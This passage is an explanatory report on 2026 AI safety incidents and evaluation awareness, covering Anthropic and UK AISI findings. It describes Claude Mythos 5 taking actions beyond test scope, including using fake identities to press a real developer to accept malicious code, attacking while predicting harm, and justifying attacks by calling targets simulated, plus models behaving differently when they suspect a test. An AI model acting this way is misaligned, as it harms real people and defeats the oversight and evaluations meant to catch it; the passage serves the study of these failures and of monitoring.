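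That review missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Evidence of the January incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, but it could not serve as a warning until someone read the relevant part of them.

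AISI also had an incident that summer, during its cybersecurity tests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the tests' intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it used fake identities to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not escape containment. AISI had no system for watching these tests in real time, but general network monitoring picked up the unusual traffic.

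These failures served as warning signs and led AISI to pause its riskiest tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI introduced real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before it resumed most of its work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both of these general tendencies in documents published with earlier models, but this warning did not prevent the incidents.

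Experts disagree about how relevant the incidents are to ordinary use. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that a system asked to hack will hack, and stressed the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research took the incidents more seriously, because agents from several developers had chosen routes that nobody had authorised.

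Better prediction might not have prevented AISI's incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it could predict the harm. In those situations, if they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

### Agents that suspect a test

Developers try to find failures before release by testing models in simulated situations, but a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, evidence from the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a specific choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic says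 little about whether this suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Agents that fail only in simulation could leave either fewer warning signs or more. In the recreated tests, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But a model might also drop a bad action because it predicts that a tester would notice. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in this kind of test. The improvement may have come from better training or from the models recognising the test.

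Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because if the office agent deleted nothing important during a trial week, it might have learned to value old records, or it might have predicted that someone was checking.
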